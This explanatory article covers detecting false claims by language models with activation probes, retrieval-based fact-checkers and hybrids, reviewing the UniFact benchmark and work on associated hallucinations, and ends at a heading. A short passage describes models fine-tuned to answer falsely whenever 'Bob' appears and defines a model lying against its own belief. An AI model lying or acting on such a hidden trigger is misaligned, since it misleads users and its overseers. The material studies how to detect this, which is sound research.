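# Combining activation probes with outside evidence to judge whether a language model's claims are true

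## What probes, searches and judges measure

A large language model can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one, so people who rely on its output need ways to check individual claims. Some methods use the model's activations, the numbers its internal layers compute while it reads or writes text. A small classifier called a probe can estimate from these numbers whether a statement is false. Other methods use outside evidence, which can come from documents found by a search or from the knowledge of a second language model acting as a judge. The target model is the one whose claims are being checked.

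In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) fed the sentence "The Earth is flat" to Facebook's open model OPT-6.7b, and their probe gave the sentence a 0.03 probability of being true. A document search would produce passages about the shape of the Earth and a label for the sentence, such as "refuted". A judge would see only the sentence and a question about its truth, and would answer "false". All three results agree here, but the probe's number describes how OPT processes the sentence, the label describes how the sentence relates to certain documents, and the judge's answer depends on what another model learned in training.

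OPT's own word probabilities are also an internal signal, but they are misleading in this example. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" a probability about 18,000 times that of "The world is round and rotates". Longer sentences get lower probabilities, and the flat-Earth phrase is probably common in the training text.

### How a linear probe is built

To build a probe, researchers start with statements already known to be true or false. Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 of them, mostly from tables. For example, a row about hydrogen gives the true statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and swapping in a number from another row gives the false "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". Researchers then run each statement through the target model and record its activations. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 layers, and each produces 4,096 numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). Many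 studies keep only the numbers for the final token because that position has gathered information from the whole sentence, as Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) explain in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. Others average the numbers across all the tokens.

Write h for the activations of one statement at one layer, and μ for the average over all training statements. A linear probe computes

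p = σ(w · (h − μ) + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w holds one weight per activation and b is a constant, which some versions leave out. The weighted sum can be any number, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1, so a sum of 0 gives 0.5 and a sum of 2.2 gives about 0.9. Logistic regression chooses w and b so that p is near 1 for one class of training statements and near 0 for the other. If false statements are labeled 1, p estimates the probability that a statement is false. Azaria and Mitchell labeled true statements 1, so their low score for the flat Earth statement meant "false". Training the probe does not change the target model.

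Researchers call w a "truth direction" because it is a direction in the space of activations, and there is more than one way to find it. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used the direction from the average activation of false statements to the average of true ones. The resulting probes were about as accurate as logistic regression, but the two directions differed in their effect when added to the activations of LLaMA-2-13B while it labelled false translations. For probes trained on statements about cities and their negations, the difference of averages moved the model's output 85% of the way to how it treats true statements, compared with 33% for the logistic-regression direction. High probe accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model itself uses what the probe has found.

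The next choice is which layer to probe. Researchers usually fit a probe at every layer and keep the one that best separates true from false statements held back from training. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that accuracy peaks in the middle layers, and *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) chose layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B after comparing layers across several domains.

A narrow test set can hide faults in probes from early layers. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B using sentences like "The city of Paris is in France", and these were nearly perfect on similar sentences from layer 4 onwards. But on negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 rated true sentences false and false ones true. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the faulty sort of probe may detect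 a close association between two names, such as Beijing and China, which goes with truth in plain sentences but with falsehood in negated ones.

The last choice is the threshold, the score at which the probe's output counts as a warning. Many studies use 0.5. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) describes two alternatives: the value that maximises the share of errors caught minus the share of correct cases flagged (the Youden threshold), or the value that only 1% of correct cases exceed. The choice can matter a good deal. Azaria and Mitchell also tested their probes on 245 sentences that OPT had written itself. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe on layer 28 classified 64% correctly; their probes tended to classify plausible sentences as true. When the researchers used 30% of the sentences to choose a stricter threshold, which averaged 0.88, accuracy on the rest rose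 to 71%. Choosing the stricter threshold required labelled examples from the new setting.

The first probes of this kind date from 2022 and 2023. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) used no truth labels. Its method, contrast-consistent search, answers each question with both "Yes" and "No", then looks for a direction along which the two probabilities, p₁ and p₂, add up to one without both being one half. It does this by minimising (p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)². Over ten datasets and five models, it averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for bias towards one answer. Azaria and Mitchell's method, SAPLMA, first appeared in April 2023 and trained a small neural network on labelled data instead of a linear probe. On topics absent from its training data, it averaged 71% accuracy for OPT-6.7b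 and 83% for LLaMA-2-7B. *LUMOS* (2026) still uses SAPLMA, applying it to multiple-choice questions and choosing the layer on held-out data.

### How a fact-checking pipeline reaches a verdict

Fact-checking systems treat a text as a set of separate claims. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) describes a pipeline that follows a 2023 design by Min and colleagues. A language model first breaks each sentence into atomic claims, which are single statements that someone could check without the original text. For each claim, the system finds relevant pages, cuts them into chunks and keeps the five chunks that best match the claim. Another language model then reads the claim with these chunks and decides whether they support it. Splitting matters because a sentence often contains both true and false claims. In an example from *CAAFC* (2026), one text contains the claims "Paris is the capital of Germany",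 which the evidence contradicts, and "Paris has the Eiffel Tower", which it confirms.

Systems differ in the labels they allow. *ElementCheck* (2026) labels a claim "supported" if the search results back every part of it and contradict none. It labels a claim "refuted" if some result contradicts a part and no result supports that same part. Everything else is "not enough evidence", including claims on which the sources conflict. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) has a separate label for conflicting evidence. The Min pipeline, in the version that *Stick to What You Know* used to build its training data, has only "supported" and "not supported". Claims that the documents contradict therefore get the same label as claims they never mention, so "not supported" in this scheme doesn't necessarily mean that a claim is false.

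A fact-checker's verdict also depends on what its search finds. *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that credited the theme song of the television series *S.W.A.T.* to Michel Legrand and Al Burton, though Barry De Vorzon wrote it. The checker flagged the answer when the search found a passage naming De Vorzon, but passed it as factual when the search found nothing relevant.

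In that second situation, the checking model relies almost entirely on its own knowledge, as judges normally do. Azaria and Mitchell asked the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to mark each of OPT's 245 sentences true or false. It agreed with the human labels on 84% of them, compared with 71% for the probe on most of the same sentences. GPT-4 was far more knowledgeable than OPT-6.7b, so the gap is little evidence that judging is more accurate than probing. The labels were also open to dispute, although three people had made them with the help of web searches and almost always agreed. All three marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, but it is true in winter.

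### Truth and belief

Whether a claim is false and whether the model believes it is false are separate questions. Here, a model "believes" a claim if its internal state treats the claim as true. Suppose a model writes a sentence about the capital of Australia, which is Canberra. The sentence can be true or false, and the model can believe it is true or believe it is false, so there are four possibilities.

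| | The model believes the claim | The model disbelieves the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **The claim is true** | It holds that the capital is Canberra and writes "Canberra" | It holds that the capital is Sydney, has instructions to answer wrongly, and happens to write "Canberra" |
| **The claim is false** | It holds that the capital is Sydney and writes "Sydney": an honest error | It holds that the capital is Canberra and writes "Sydney": a lie |

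Some definitions of lying also require an intent to mislead. And a model may have no settled view. Azaria and Mitchell point out that a model writes one word at a time, so once it has written "Tiztoutine has a population of", it must supply a number even if its training data never contained one. That number is a guess, which fits neither column well.

Documents can in principle separate the rows of the table but not the columns, because checking "Sydney" against an encyclopedia gives the same result whatever the model had in its activations. The same is true of a judge that assesses the claim, within the limits of its knowledge. A judge asked whether a reply is honest has to infer the model's belief from indirect evidence, such as how likely a model of that kind is to know the answer.

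It is less clear whether a probe measures truth or the model's belief. Its training labels normally record truth, but if the target model's beliefs about the training facts are nearly all correct, truth and belief coincide on the training set. A probe that tracks either one will fit equally well, and only claims the model gets wrong can show which one it tracks. Marks and Tegmark chose simple facts that their models were very likely to get right, and they concede that they cannot distinguish truth from related properties such as "commonly believed" or "verifiable". The early-layer probes that failed on the word "not" were tracking some other property that correlated with truth in the training sentences.

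Honest errors are hard for any internal signal to catch. If the model treats a false claim as true, a probe that reads belief will pass it. Detectors based on the model's uncertainty also often fail when the model is highly confident in a wrong answer, as Alansari and Luqman (2025) note in their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*. Checking claims against documents does not have this weakness, which is one reason to expect internal and external checks to fail on different claims.

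A probe can help when a model makes a false claim that it doesn't believe. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* used models fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, especially in the middle layers, usually recovered the correct answer even when the model gave a false one. Because these models were trained to give false answers, the result doesn't establish whether probes built to catch lies track belief in less contrived settings.

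Disagreement between a probe and a model's answer is not enough to show that the model knew better and lied. In one example from *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023), a model was asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer. It gave "yes" a probability of 0.70, while a probe on its activations gave a probability of 0.9 that this answer was incorrect. Across two older models and three datasets, the researchers found such confident disagreements in significant numbers on only one dataset, where the probe also made many errors. Far more often, either the probe or the model was unsure.

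### Measuring how well a detector works

Suppose a probe scores ten claims, two of them false, and a higher score means a claim is more likely to be false. The false claims get 0.9 and 0.4. The true ones get 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and four scores of 0.1.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen false claim scores above a randomly chosen true one. There are 16 such pairs, and the false claim scores higher in all but one, where it scores 0.4 and the true claim 0.6, so the AUROC is 15/16, or 0.94. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value near 0 means the ranking is reversed, and Poulis and colleagues found such values for their early-layer probes on negated sentences.

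With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags the claims at 0.9 and 0.6. It catches one of the two false claims and wrongly flags one of the eight true ones, a false positive rate of 12.5%. Its accuracy is 80%, the same as that of a detector that never flags anything. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of false claims caught and the share of true claims passed. It is (50% + 87.5%) / 2, or about 69%, for the probe and 50% for the detector that flags nothing. At a threshold of 0.35, the probe catches both false claims and its balanced accuracy rises to 94%. The AUROC stays the same because the scores haven't changed.

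When most claims are true, even a modest false positive rate can produce more wrong flags than correct ones. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used a language model with web search to label names, dates and citations. In a test with planted errors, the model caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. If one item in ten were false, those rates would produce about 81 correct flags and 142 wrong ones per thousand items.

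Scores are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so about 30% of the claims that score around 0.3 should turn out false. Halving every score in the example would change every probability but not the AUROC. Calibration therefore matters when the score is averaged with one from another source. Liu and colleagues found that their probes were well calibrated, while GPT-J's direct answers were poorly calibrated on two of the three datasets. They attribute much of the probes' advantage to this difference in calibration.

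Each of these figures applies only to the property that was labeled. Goel and colleagues planted wrong intermediate results in chains of arithmetic and trained probes to detect them. The probes reached an AUROC above 0.98 on all five model variants tested, but they did little better than chance at predicting whether the planted error would make the final answer wrong.

### Ways to combine the sources

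Fusion combines scores from several sources into one. Su and colleagues use a weighted average, λ × (internal score) + (1 − λ) × (evidence score), with λ fixed at 0.5. Liu and colleagues apply the same formula to a probe and the model's own answer, and choose λ on 500 labelled examples.

Routing uses the result from one source to decide whether to consult another. Su and colleagues also built a system that checks documents first and uses an internal signal only if the evidence is inconclusive. *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (2026) starts with an already available document and searches the web only when the checking model is uncertain.

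Outside evidence can also serve as training data for the probe. Obeso and colleagues train probes on verdicts from web search, so the finished probe runs without searching. A developer can also give the probe's score to a judge, which weighs it alongside the text and any other information it has.

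## Internal detectors and fact-checkers compared on the same answers

To find out whether internal signals and outside evidence catch different errors, researchers have to test both on the same answers. Most older test sets don't allow this. Fact-checking benchmarks such as FEVER (2018) contain fixed, labeled sentences, which is all a fact-checker needs, but no record of a model writing them. There are therefore no word probabilities or activations to examine, and no model to ask for a second answer. A probe can still score a sentence if some model reads it, as OPT did in Azaria and Mitchell's experiments, but the score then describes the model reading the claim, not the claim's source. Other test sets store the outputs of particular models, but these become dated and can't show how a detector works on a new model.

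Su and colleagues addressed this in December 2025 with UniFact, a framework that stores questions instead of answers. Any open model can generate new answers to the questions, and internal detectors and fact-checkers then score those same answers.

### How UniFact works

In the first stage, the target model (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct) answers each question while the software records its activations and word probabilities. The software also collects five extra sampled answers for the detectors that need them. The questions come from five public datasets, 500 from each. TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA mostly ask for single facts, while 2WikiMultihopQA and HotpotQA need facts from more than one article. These last two include "bridge" questions, which depend on an intermediate fact such as the birthplace of a film's director, and "comparison" questions, such as "Which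 band formed first, Awolnation or Foo Fighters?"

In the second stage, a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, labels each answer. It receives the question, the new answer, the dataset's reference answer and, where the dataset has them, reference passages. It is instructed to use only this material. An answer counts as a hallucination if it contains significant errors or details that the reference material doesn't support.

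Su and colleagues removed refusals and had four undergraduates check these labels on 1,602 answers. The students agreed with 97.42% of the 890 "hallucination" labels and 99.02% of the 712 "correct" labels. The roughly 30 disagreements are too few to change the results much. However, the students were checking existing labels, which tends to produce more agreement than labelling from scratch.

In the third stage, every detector scores the same answers and is measured by AUROC against the same labels. The fact-checkers search 21 million Wikipedia passages of about 100 words each with BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, and receive the top three. They are not given the reference passages.

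Only two of the study's thirteen internal detectors read activations: SAPLMA, the classifier from Azaria and Mitchell, and MIND, a small neural network that uses the model's final layer. Three others use word probabilities. One, LNPE, averages the entropy of the model's predictions over the answer, so it is high when the model spread probability across many possible next words. EUBHD is a more elaborate method of this type. Most of the rest, including SelfCheckGPT and SEU, compare the answer with others sampled from the same model, on the theory that a model's answers are more consistent when it knows a fact than when it makes one up. P(True) uses the probability the model assigns to its own answer being true.

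Two of the four fact-checkers use Qwen2.5-32B to read the passages and rate the answer from 0 to 1. The other two use BERT, a much smaller and older model that Su and colleagues trained for the task. For each model, one fact-checker searches with the question alone (LLM-Q and BERT-Q) and the other searches with the question and answer together (LLM-QA and BERT-QA).

### Results for single detectors

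The table gives AUROCs for MIND, for the best of the other internal detectors, and for the best fact-checker. MIND beat SAPLMA in every row.

| Target model and questions | MIND (activations) | Best other internal detector | Best fact-checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, bridge | 0.57 | 0.70 (LNPE) | 0.65 (BERT-Q) |
| Llama, comparison (2Wiki) | 0.69 | 0.76 (LNPE) | 0.78 (BERT-QA) |
| Llama, comparison (HotpotQA) | 0.73 | 0.75 (LNPE) | 0.74 (BERT-Q) |
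| Llama, Natural Questions | 0.61 | 0.76 (SelfCheckGPT) | 0.75 (LLM-QA) |
| Llama, PopQA | 0.80 | 0.74 (SAPLMA) | 0.83 (BERT-Q) |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.77 (SelfCheckGPT) | 0.74 (BERT-QA) |
| Qwen, bridge | 0.72 | 0.57 (SelfCheckGPT) | 0.59 (LLM-Q) |
| Qwen, comparison (2Wiki) | 0.48 | 0.74 (P(True)) | 0.64 (BERT-Q) |
| Qwen, comparison (HotpotQA) | 0.61 | 0.73 (SEU) | 0.77 (LLM-QA) |
| Qwen, Natural Questions | 0.62 | 0.70 (P(True)) | 0.75 (LLM-QA) |
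| Qwen, PopQA | 0.56 | 0.81 (EUBHD) | 0.76 (BERT-Q) |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 0.62 | 0.74 (SEU) | 0.81 (LLM-QA) |

An internal detector leads in seven rows and a fact-checker in five. This count overstates the advantage of internal detectors, because it compares the best of thirteen internal detectors with the best of four fact-checkers, and nobody could know in advance which of the thirteen to use. If one method had to be used for all twelve rows, the two approaches would do about equally well, since the internal detector LNPE averages 0.688 and the fact-checker BERT-QA averages 0.690.

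Many of the gaps are also small compared with the sampling error. The project's code page, *UniFact*, lists 200 hallucinated and 300 correct answers for Llama on TriviaQA. With samples of this size, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.02.

Rankings vary widely between target models. On PopQA, MIND falls from 0.80 for Llama to 0.56 for Qwen, while P(True) rises from 0.29 to 0.62. Su and colleagues describe the fact-checkers as more stable, but LLM-QA also changes from 0.49 to 0.68 on the same dataset.

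### Why the activation-based detectors did poorly

MIND averages 0.65 over the twelve rows. SAPLMA averages 0.56 and falls below 0.5 in three of them. However, the two probes were at a disadvantage in their training data. According to the code page, each probe was trained on its own dataset, while the BERT fact-checkers were trained on model answers that UniFact's labeller had marked, using questions kept out of the test.

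*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested internal detectors on 17 datasets, training the probes on labelled answers from each dataset and testing them on other answers from the same dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, SAPLMA reached 0.92 and MIND 0.87, compared with 0.60 and 0.75 in UniFact. Training doesn't explain all of that rise, because a score based on word probabilities, which needs no training, reached 0.91, while its nearest equivalent in UniFact reached 0.75. OpenHalDet's answers or labels therefore probably made correct and incorrect answers easier to tell apart. But SAPLMA also improved relative to the untrained score, from about 15 points behind in UniFact to level with it in OpenHalDet, and it was ahead by 0.81 to 0.76 over eight question-answering datasets. The choice of layer is unlikely to explain the difference, since OpenHalDet reads the final layer by default,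 as UniFact's code also appears to do.

In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) tested probes on new questions after training them on three small models' answers to 20,000 TriviaQA questions. Ordinary probes, trained on "correct" and "incorrect" labels, scored between 0.62 and 0.77 on new TriviaQA questions but only 0.54 to 0.64 on PopQA. One suspected cause of the drop is that such probes pick up surface features, such as answer length, that correlate with errors in one dataset but not in another.

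To remove these cues, the researchers added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to tell whether the added word was right. Each answer appeared equally often with the right word and the wrong one, so its length or style no longer helped. The new probes did better in five of six tests on unfamiliar datasets, though PopQA scores were still only 0.57 to 0.68. Part of the improvement may come from a change in position, because the ordinary probes read activations at the end of the answer and the new ones read them at the added word.

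### What the hybrids gained

Four of the five hybrids that Su and colleagues tested rescale an internal score and a fact-checker's score so that a higher score means a hallucination is more likely, then average the two with equal weight.

The fifth, which they call the pipeline, is their documents-first system. If a fact-checker based on LLM-QA finds that the passages support or contradict the answer, the system uses that verdict. If the passages don't contain enough information, it uses an internal score such as LNPE instead.

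| Target model and questions | Best single detector | BERT-Q + EUBHD | BERT-Q + LNPE | BERT-QA + MIND | LLM-QA + LNPE | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, bridge | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Llama, comparison (2Wiki) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Llama, comparison (HotpotQA) | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
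| Llama, PopQA | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Qwen, bridge | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Qwen, comparison (2Wiki) | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Qwen, comparison (HotpotQA) | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Qwen, Natural Questions | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Qwen, PopQA | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
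| Qwen, TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Average | – | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

The best hybrid beats the best single detector in ten of the twelve rows, and its average lead over all twelve is 0.03. This comparison again chooses the best methods for each row after the results are known. When the same method is used for every row, the pipeline averages 0.76, about 0.07 more than LNPE or BERT-QA. Its advantage is much clearer for Llama, where it beats all the single detectors in five of six rows, than for Qwen, where it does so in only two.

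Averaging works best when both scores are informative. On Natural Questions with Llama, LNPE scores 0.74 and LLM-QA 0.75, and their average reaches 0.82. When one score is close to chance, an equal-weight average can do worse than the better score alone. On 2Wiki comparison questions with Qwen, LNPE scores 0.74 and LLM-QA 0.59, and their average scores 0.67.

Only BERT-QA + MIND includes an activation-based detector, and it has the lowest average of the five. It beats the better of its own two components in 5 of 12 rows, while BERT-Q + LNPE does so in 8. UniFact's evidence for combining internal and external checks therefore comes almost entirely from detectors that use word probabilities. It offers little evidence that a probe on activations adds anything to a fact-checker, though a probe trained on suitable data might do better.

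The pipeline's largest gain, on PopQA with Llama, is hard to interpret. The pipeline scores 0.81, compared with 0.49 for LLM-QA and 0.59 for LNPE. The LLM-QA prompt includes an instruction to treat details missing from the passages as hallucinations, so a failed search can make a correct answer look false. The pipeline adds a "not enough information" verdict, which would remove much of this fault however those answers were then scored. The paper doesn't include a version that gives all such answers the same score, with no internal signal, which would have separated the verdict's effect from the signal's.

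### Do the two families make different errors?

Su and colleagues also compared the detectors' errors directly. They turned each score into a verdict and calculated three measures for every pair of detectors: how often exactly one of the two is right, how much accuracy would rise if someone always picked the right one, and how often one is right when the other is wrong. For comparison, the last row below shows calculated values for a detector that is right 70% of the time paired with a coin flip.

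| Pair | Exactly one is right | Gain from always picking the right one | One is right when the other is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two internal detectors | 31.5% | 11.8 points | 50.3% |
| Two fact-checkers | 37.9% | 10.2 points | 49.6% |
| One of each | 42.8% | 14.4 points | 63.4% |
| A 70% detector and a coin flip | 50% | 15 points | 60% |

Mixed pairs do better than same-family pairs on all three measures, which Su and colleagues take as strong evidence that the two approaches complement each other. But the coin flip, whose verdicts are random, does better than the mixed pairs on the first two measures. When two verdicts differ, one of them must be correct, so any disagreement improves the results on these measures, even if it is noise.

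The third measure is more informative. If two detectors' errors were unrelated, each would be right about as often when the other failed as it is overall. If the detectors are about 65% accurate, the 63% for mixed pairs is close to what unrelated errors would give, while the 50% for same-family pairs suggests that detectors in the same family share many failures. This reading is tentative because the paper doesn't report the accuracies or the threshold used for the verdicts.

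The gains in AUROC are better evidence, because averaging a good score with pure noise would normally make it worse. They would be more convincing if Su and colleagues had also reported hybrids of two internal detectors or two fact-checkers, since averaging two imperfect scores often helps even when both come from the same kind of method.

The example cases suggest why the errors differ. One answer correctly said that Taylor Momsen played Cindy Lou Who in the 2000 film *How the Grinch Stole Christmas*. A fact-checker called this a hallucination when its search found nothing about Momsen, but passed it once a search found the right passage. A failed search also let through an answer that credited the wrong composer for the *S.W.A.T.* theme. Uncertainty scores don't depend on search, so they can still flag a guess when no document is found.

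Internal detectors also raised false alarms when the wording of an answer was uncertain but the fact was not. In one example, a model correctly answered that John Ford directed *Stagecoach* and then added a remark about the film's reputation. Such a remark can be phrased many ways, so the word probabilities were spread out, and the detector treated this spread as uncertainty about the fact. A fact-checker with a passage on the film avoids this problem. This is a weakness of uncertainty methods, and the examples don't show whether probes share it. The examples also don't include a false answer judged by both an internal detector and a fact-checker, so we don't know how many errors each catches that the other misses.

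### How far the results carry

Most of UniFact's datasets draw on Wikipedia or its sister database Wikidata, so the Wikipedia collection being searched will usually contain the answer. But the search retrieves only three short passages by keyword. That is often too few for a question that needs two articles, and the best fact-checker scored only 0.59 on Qwen's answers to bridge questions.

An experiment in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) suggests how well a fact-checker can do with better evidence. Each question describes a scientist, offers two similar candidates and includes one fact that rules out one of them. For example, a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" can be Enrico Fermi but not Albert Einstein. On Llama-3.1-8B's answers, three detectors that read internal states scored 0.57 to 0.66, and three uncertainty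 methods scored 0.53 to 0.58. A checker that received the full profiles and contrasted the two candidates scored 0.99. The questions were written from those same profiles, so 0.99 is close to an upper limit for outside evidence. Much of the fact-checkers' weakness in UniFact probably comes from evidence their searches missed.

Su and colleagues kept the weights at 0.5 for every dataset, so weight tuning did not inflate the results. The choice of pairs still could have, because thirteen internal detectors and four fact-checkers allow 52 pairs, and the paper reports four without explaining how they were selected. The best pair also depends on the model being checked. Among the averages, BERT-Q + LNPE does best overall for Llama and LLM-QA + LNPE does best for Qwen, so a developer would need labelled answers from their own model to choose between them.

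The BERT fact-checkers' success may not come entirely from using the evidence. On PopQA with Llama, BERT-Q scores 0.83 and LLM-Q 0.51, although both read the same three passages and LLM-Q is the far more capable reader. BERT was trained on labelled answers, so it could have learned which kinds of question tend to produce errors. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) explains that a model makes more mistakes in some domains and question formats than in others, and a trained detector can use this pattern to predict errors without assessing the answer. Running BERT without any passages would test for this. Answer length would be another useful baseline, since *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that it can match complex detectors.

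Refusals may distort the PopQA results too. Su and colleagues removed them before the human check, but the TriviaQA scores on the code page cover all 500 answers, which suggests that refusals stayed in the main test. PopQA asks about many obscure or ambiguous names, and Bhandari and colleagues found that their models asked for clarification far more often on PopQA than on TriviaQA. If the labeller marks such replies as inaccurate, a trained detector can score well just by recognising them. Sampling methods would be misled, because a model that declines every time looks consistent. That would explain why three sampling methods score only about 0.3 on PopQA with Llama, well below chance.

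Both target models date from 2024 and are small by current standards. More than half of the answers in the human check were hallucinations. Stronger models would make far fewer mistakes on these questions, so the same false positive rate would produce more false alarms for each error caught. Detector rankings can also change with model size. In Li and colleagues' tests on TriviaQA, a version of SelfCheckGPT scored 0.92 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.72 on Llama-3.3-70B, while SAPLMA fell from 0.92 to 0.87.

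The kind of error may change as well. Hu and colleagues put their scientist questions to Claude Sonnet 4.6 with little thinking time, and it chose the wrong person in 24% of cases. In 61% of those errors, it answered correctly when asked about each of the two underlying facts separately. The model had the relevant knowledge but failed to apply it, and an internal detector might score such errors differently from those caused by missing knowledge.

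UniFact's answers are much shorter than most of what people ask language models to write. The software stops each answer at 30 tokens, sometimes in the middle of a sentence, and each answer gets a single label. A long reply would first have to be split into atomic claims, each with its own search and internal score. Results for internal detectors on other tasks vary widely. With Llama-3.1-8B, Li and colleagues found that SAPLMA reached 0.93 on calls to software tools, but none of their 16 detectors exceeded 0.68 on summaries of news articles.

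## False answers that look like correct recall inside the model

UniFact gives every wrong answer the same label, but a model can go wrong because it has no information and guesses, or because it follows a strong association to the wrong answer. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) separated these two kinds and tested probes on each. The probes detected most of the guesses but could barely distinguish the errors caused by false associations from correct answers.

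Cheang and colleagues give the example of Barack Obama, whom training texts often mention together with Chicago. A model that has learned this link can complete both "Barack Obama studied in the city of" and "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The researchers count the first answer as correct and the second as false, since Obama was born in Honolulu. (Obama actually taught in Chicago and studied elsewhere, but the example works equally well with "taught".) Much the same computation leads to both answers, so the activations may offer little to tell them apart. The researchers call the false answer an associated hallucination. An unassociated hallucination doesn't come from anything the model has learned about the subject, as when a model with no information about a woman named Brenda Johnston gives her birthplace as Portland.

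### Sorting the errors

Cheang and colleagues turned facts about people from Wikidata into 12,293 unfinished sentences, each missing a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. These were the only kinds of fact tested, so the city questions are illustrations rather than examples from the study. LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 completed each sentence with their most probable words. Both were base models, which lack the training that turns a model into a chat assistant. Software compared each answer with Wikidata, and a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, judged the answers that did not match exactly.

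The sorting of wrong answers relies on an account of recall that Geva and colleagues proposed in 2023. When a model reads "The name of the father of Barack Obama is", its early layers add what it has learned about Obama to the tokens of his name. In the middle layers, attention (the mechanism that passes information between tokens) carries this information to the last token, and the upper layers extract the answer from it. Cheang and colleagues ran the prompts again with attention from the subject's tokens blocked. The last token then still received the information that the answer should be somebody's father, but not whose father.

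They measured how much the blocking changed the model's probabilities for the next token. If P is the distribution before blocking, Q the distribution after it and M the average of the two, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M),

where the sums run over all possible next tokens. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Suppose a model gives "Chicago" a probability of 0.8 and another city 0.2. If blocking changes these figures to 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is 0.40. If they start at 0.3 and 0.7 and change to 0.2 and 0.8, it is only 0.01.

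A wrong answer counts as associated if its divergence is larger than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. Associated hallucinations made up 16% of its errors and 14% of Mistral's.

### Detection and refusal

Cheang and colleagues trained separate probes for the two kinds of error, each on 1,000 errors and 1,000 correct answers, and tested them on 200 of each. They also tried three signals that don't need activations. The table gives the AUROCs for LLaMA.

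| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's last token | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the final token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the final-token probe detected 87% of the unassociated errors and wrongly flagged 7.5% of the correct answers. For associated errors, it detected 60% and wrongly flagged 32% of the correct answers. Mistral's final-token probe showed a similar gap, with an AUROC of 0.92 for unassociated errors and 0.63 for associated errors.

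The activations of guesses resemble one another more than those of correct answers or associated errors do. At layer 25 of LLaMA, their average cosine similarity to one another (1 for vectors that point the same way) was about 0.5, compared with about 0.2 within each of the other two groups. If little information about the person reaches the last token, the activation there mostly reflects the sentence template, which all prompts of one type share. The model also spreads its probability over many names when it guesses. When it has a strong association, it concentrates the probability on a few names whether or not its answer is correct, so the answer's probability doesn't help distinguish associated errors from correct answers.

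The same overlap limited an attempt to train the models to refuse. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA on 1,000 unassociated errors paired with refusals and 1,000 correct answers to keep. Afterwards it refused 82% of new prompts that had led to unassociated errors. But it refused prompts that had led to associated errors about as often as prompts it had answered correctly (28% and 29.5%). When the researchers trained on associated errors instead, the model refused only 33% of new prompts that had led to such errors.

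### Well-known subjects

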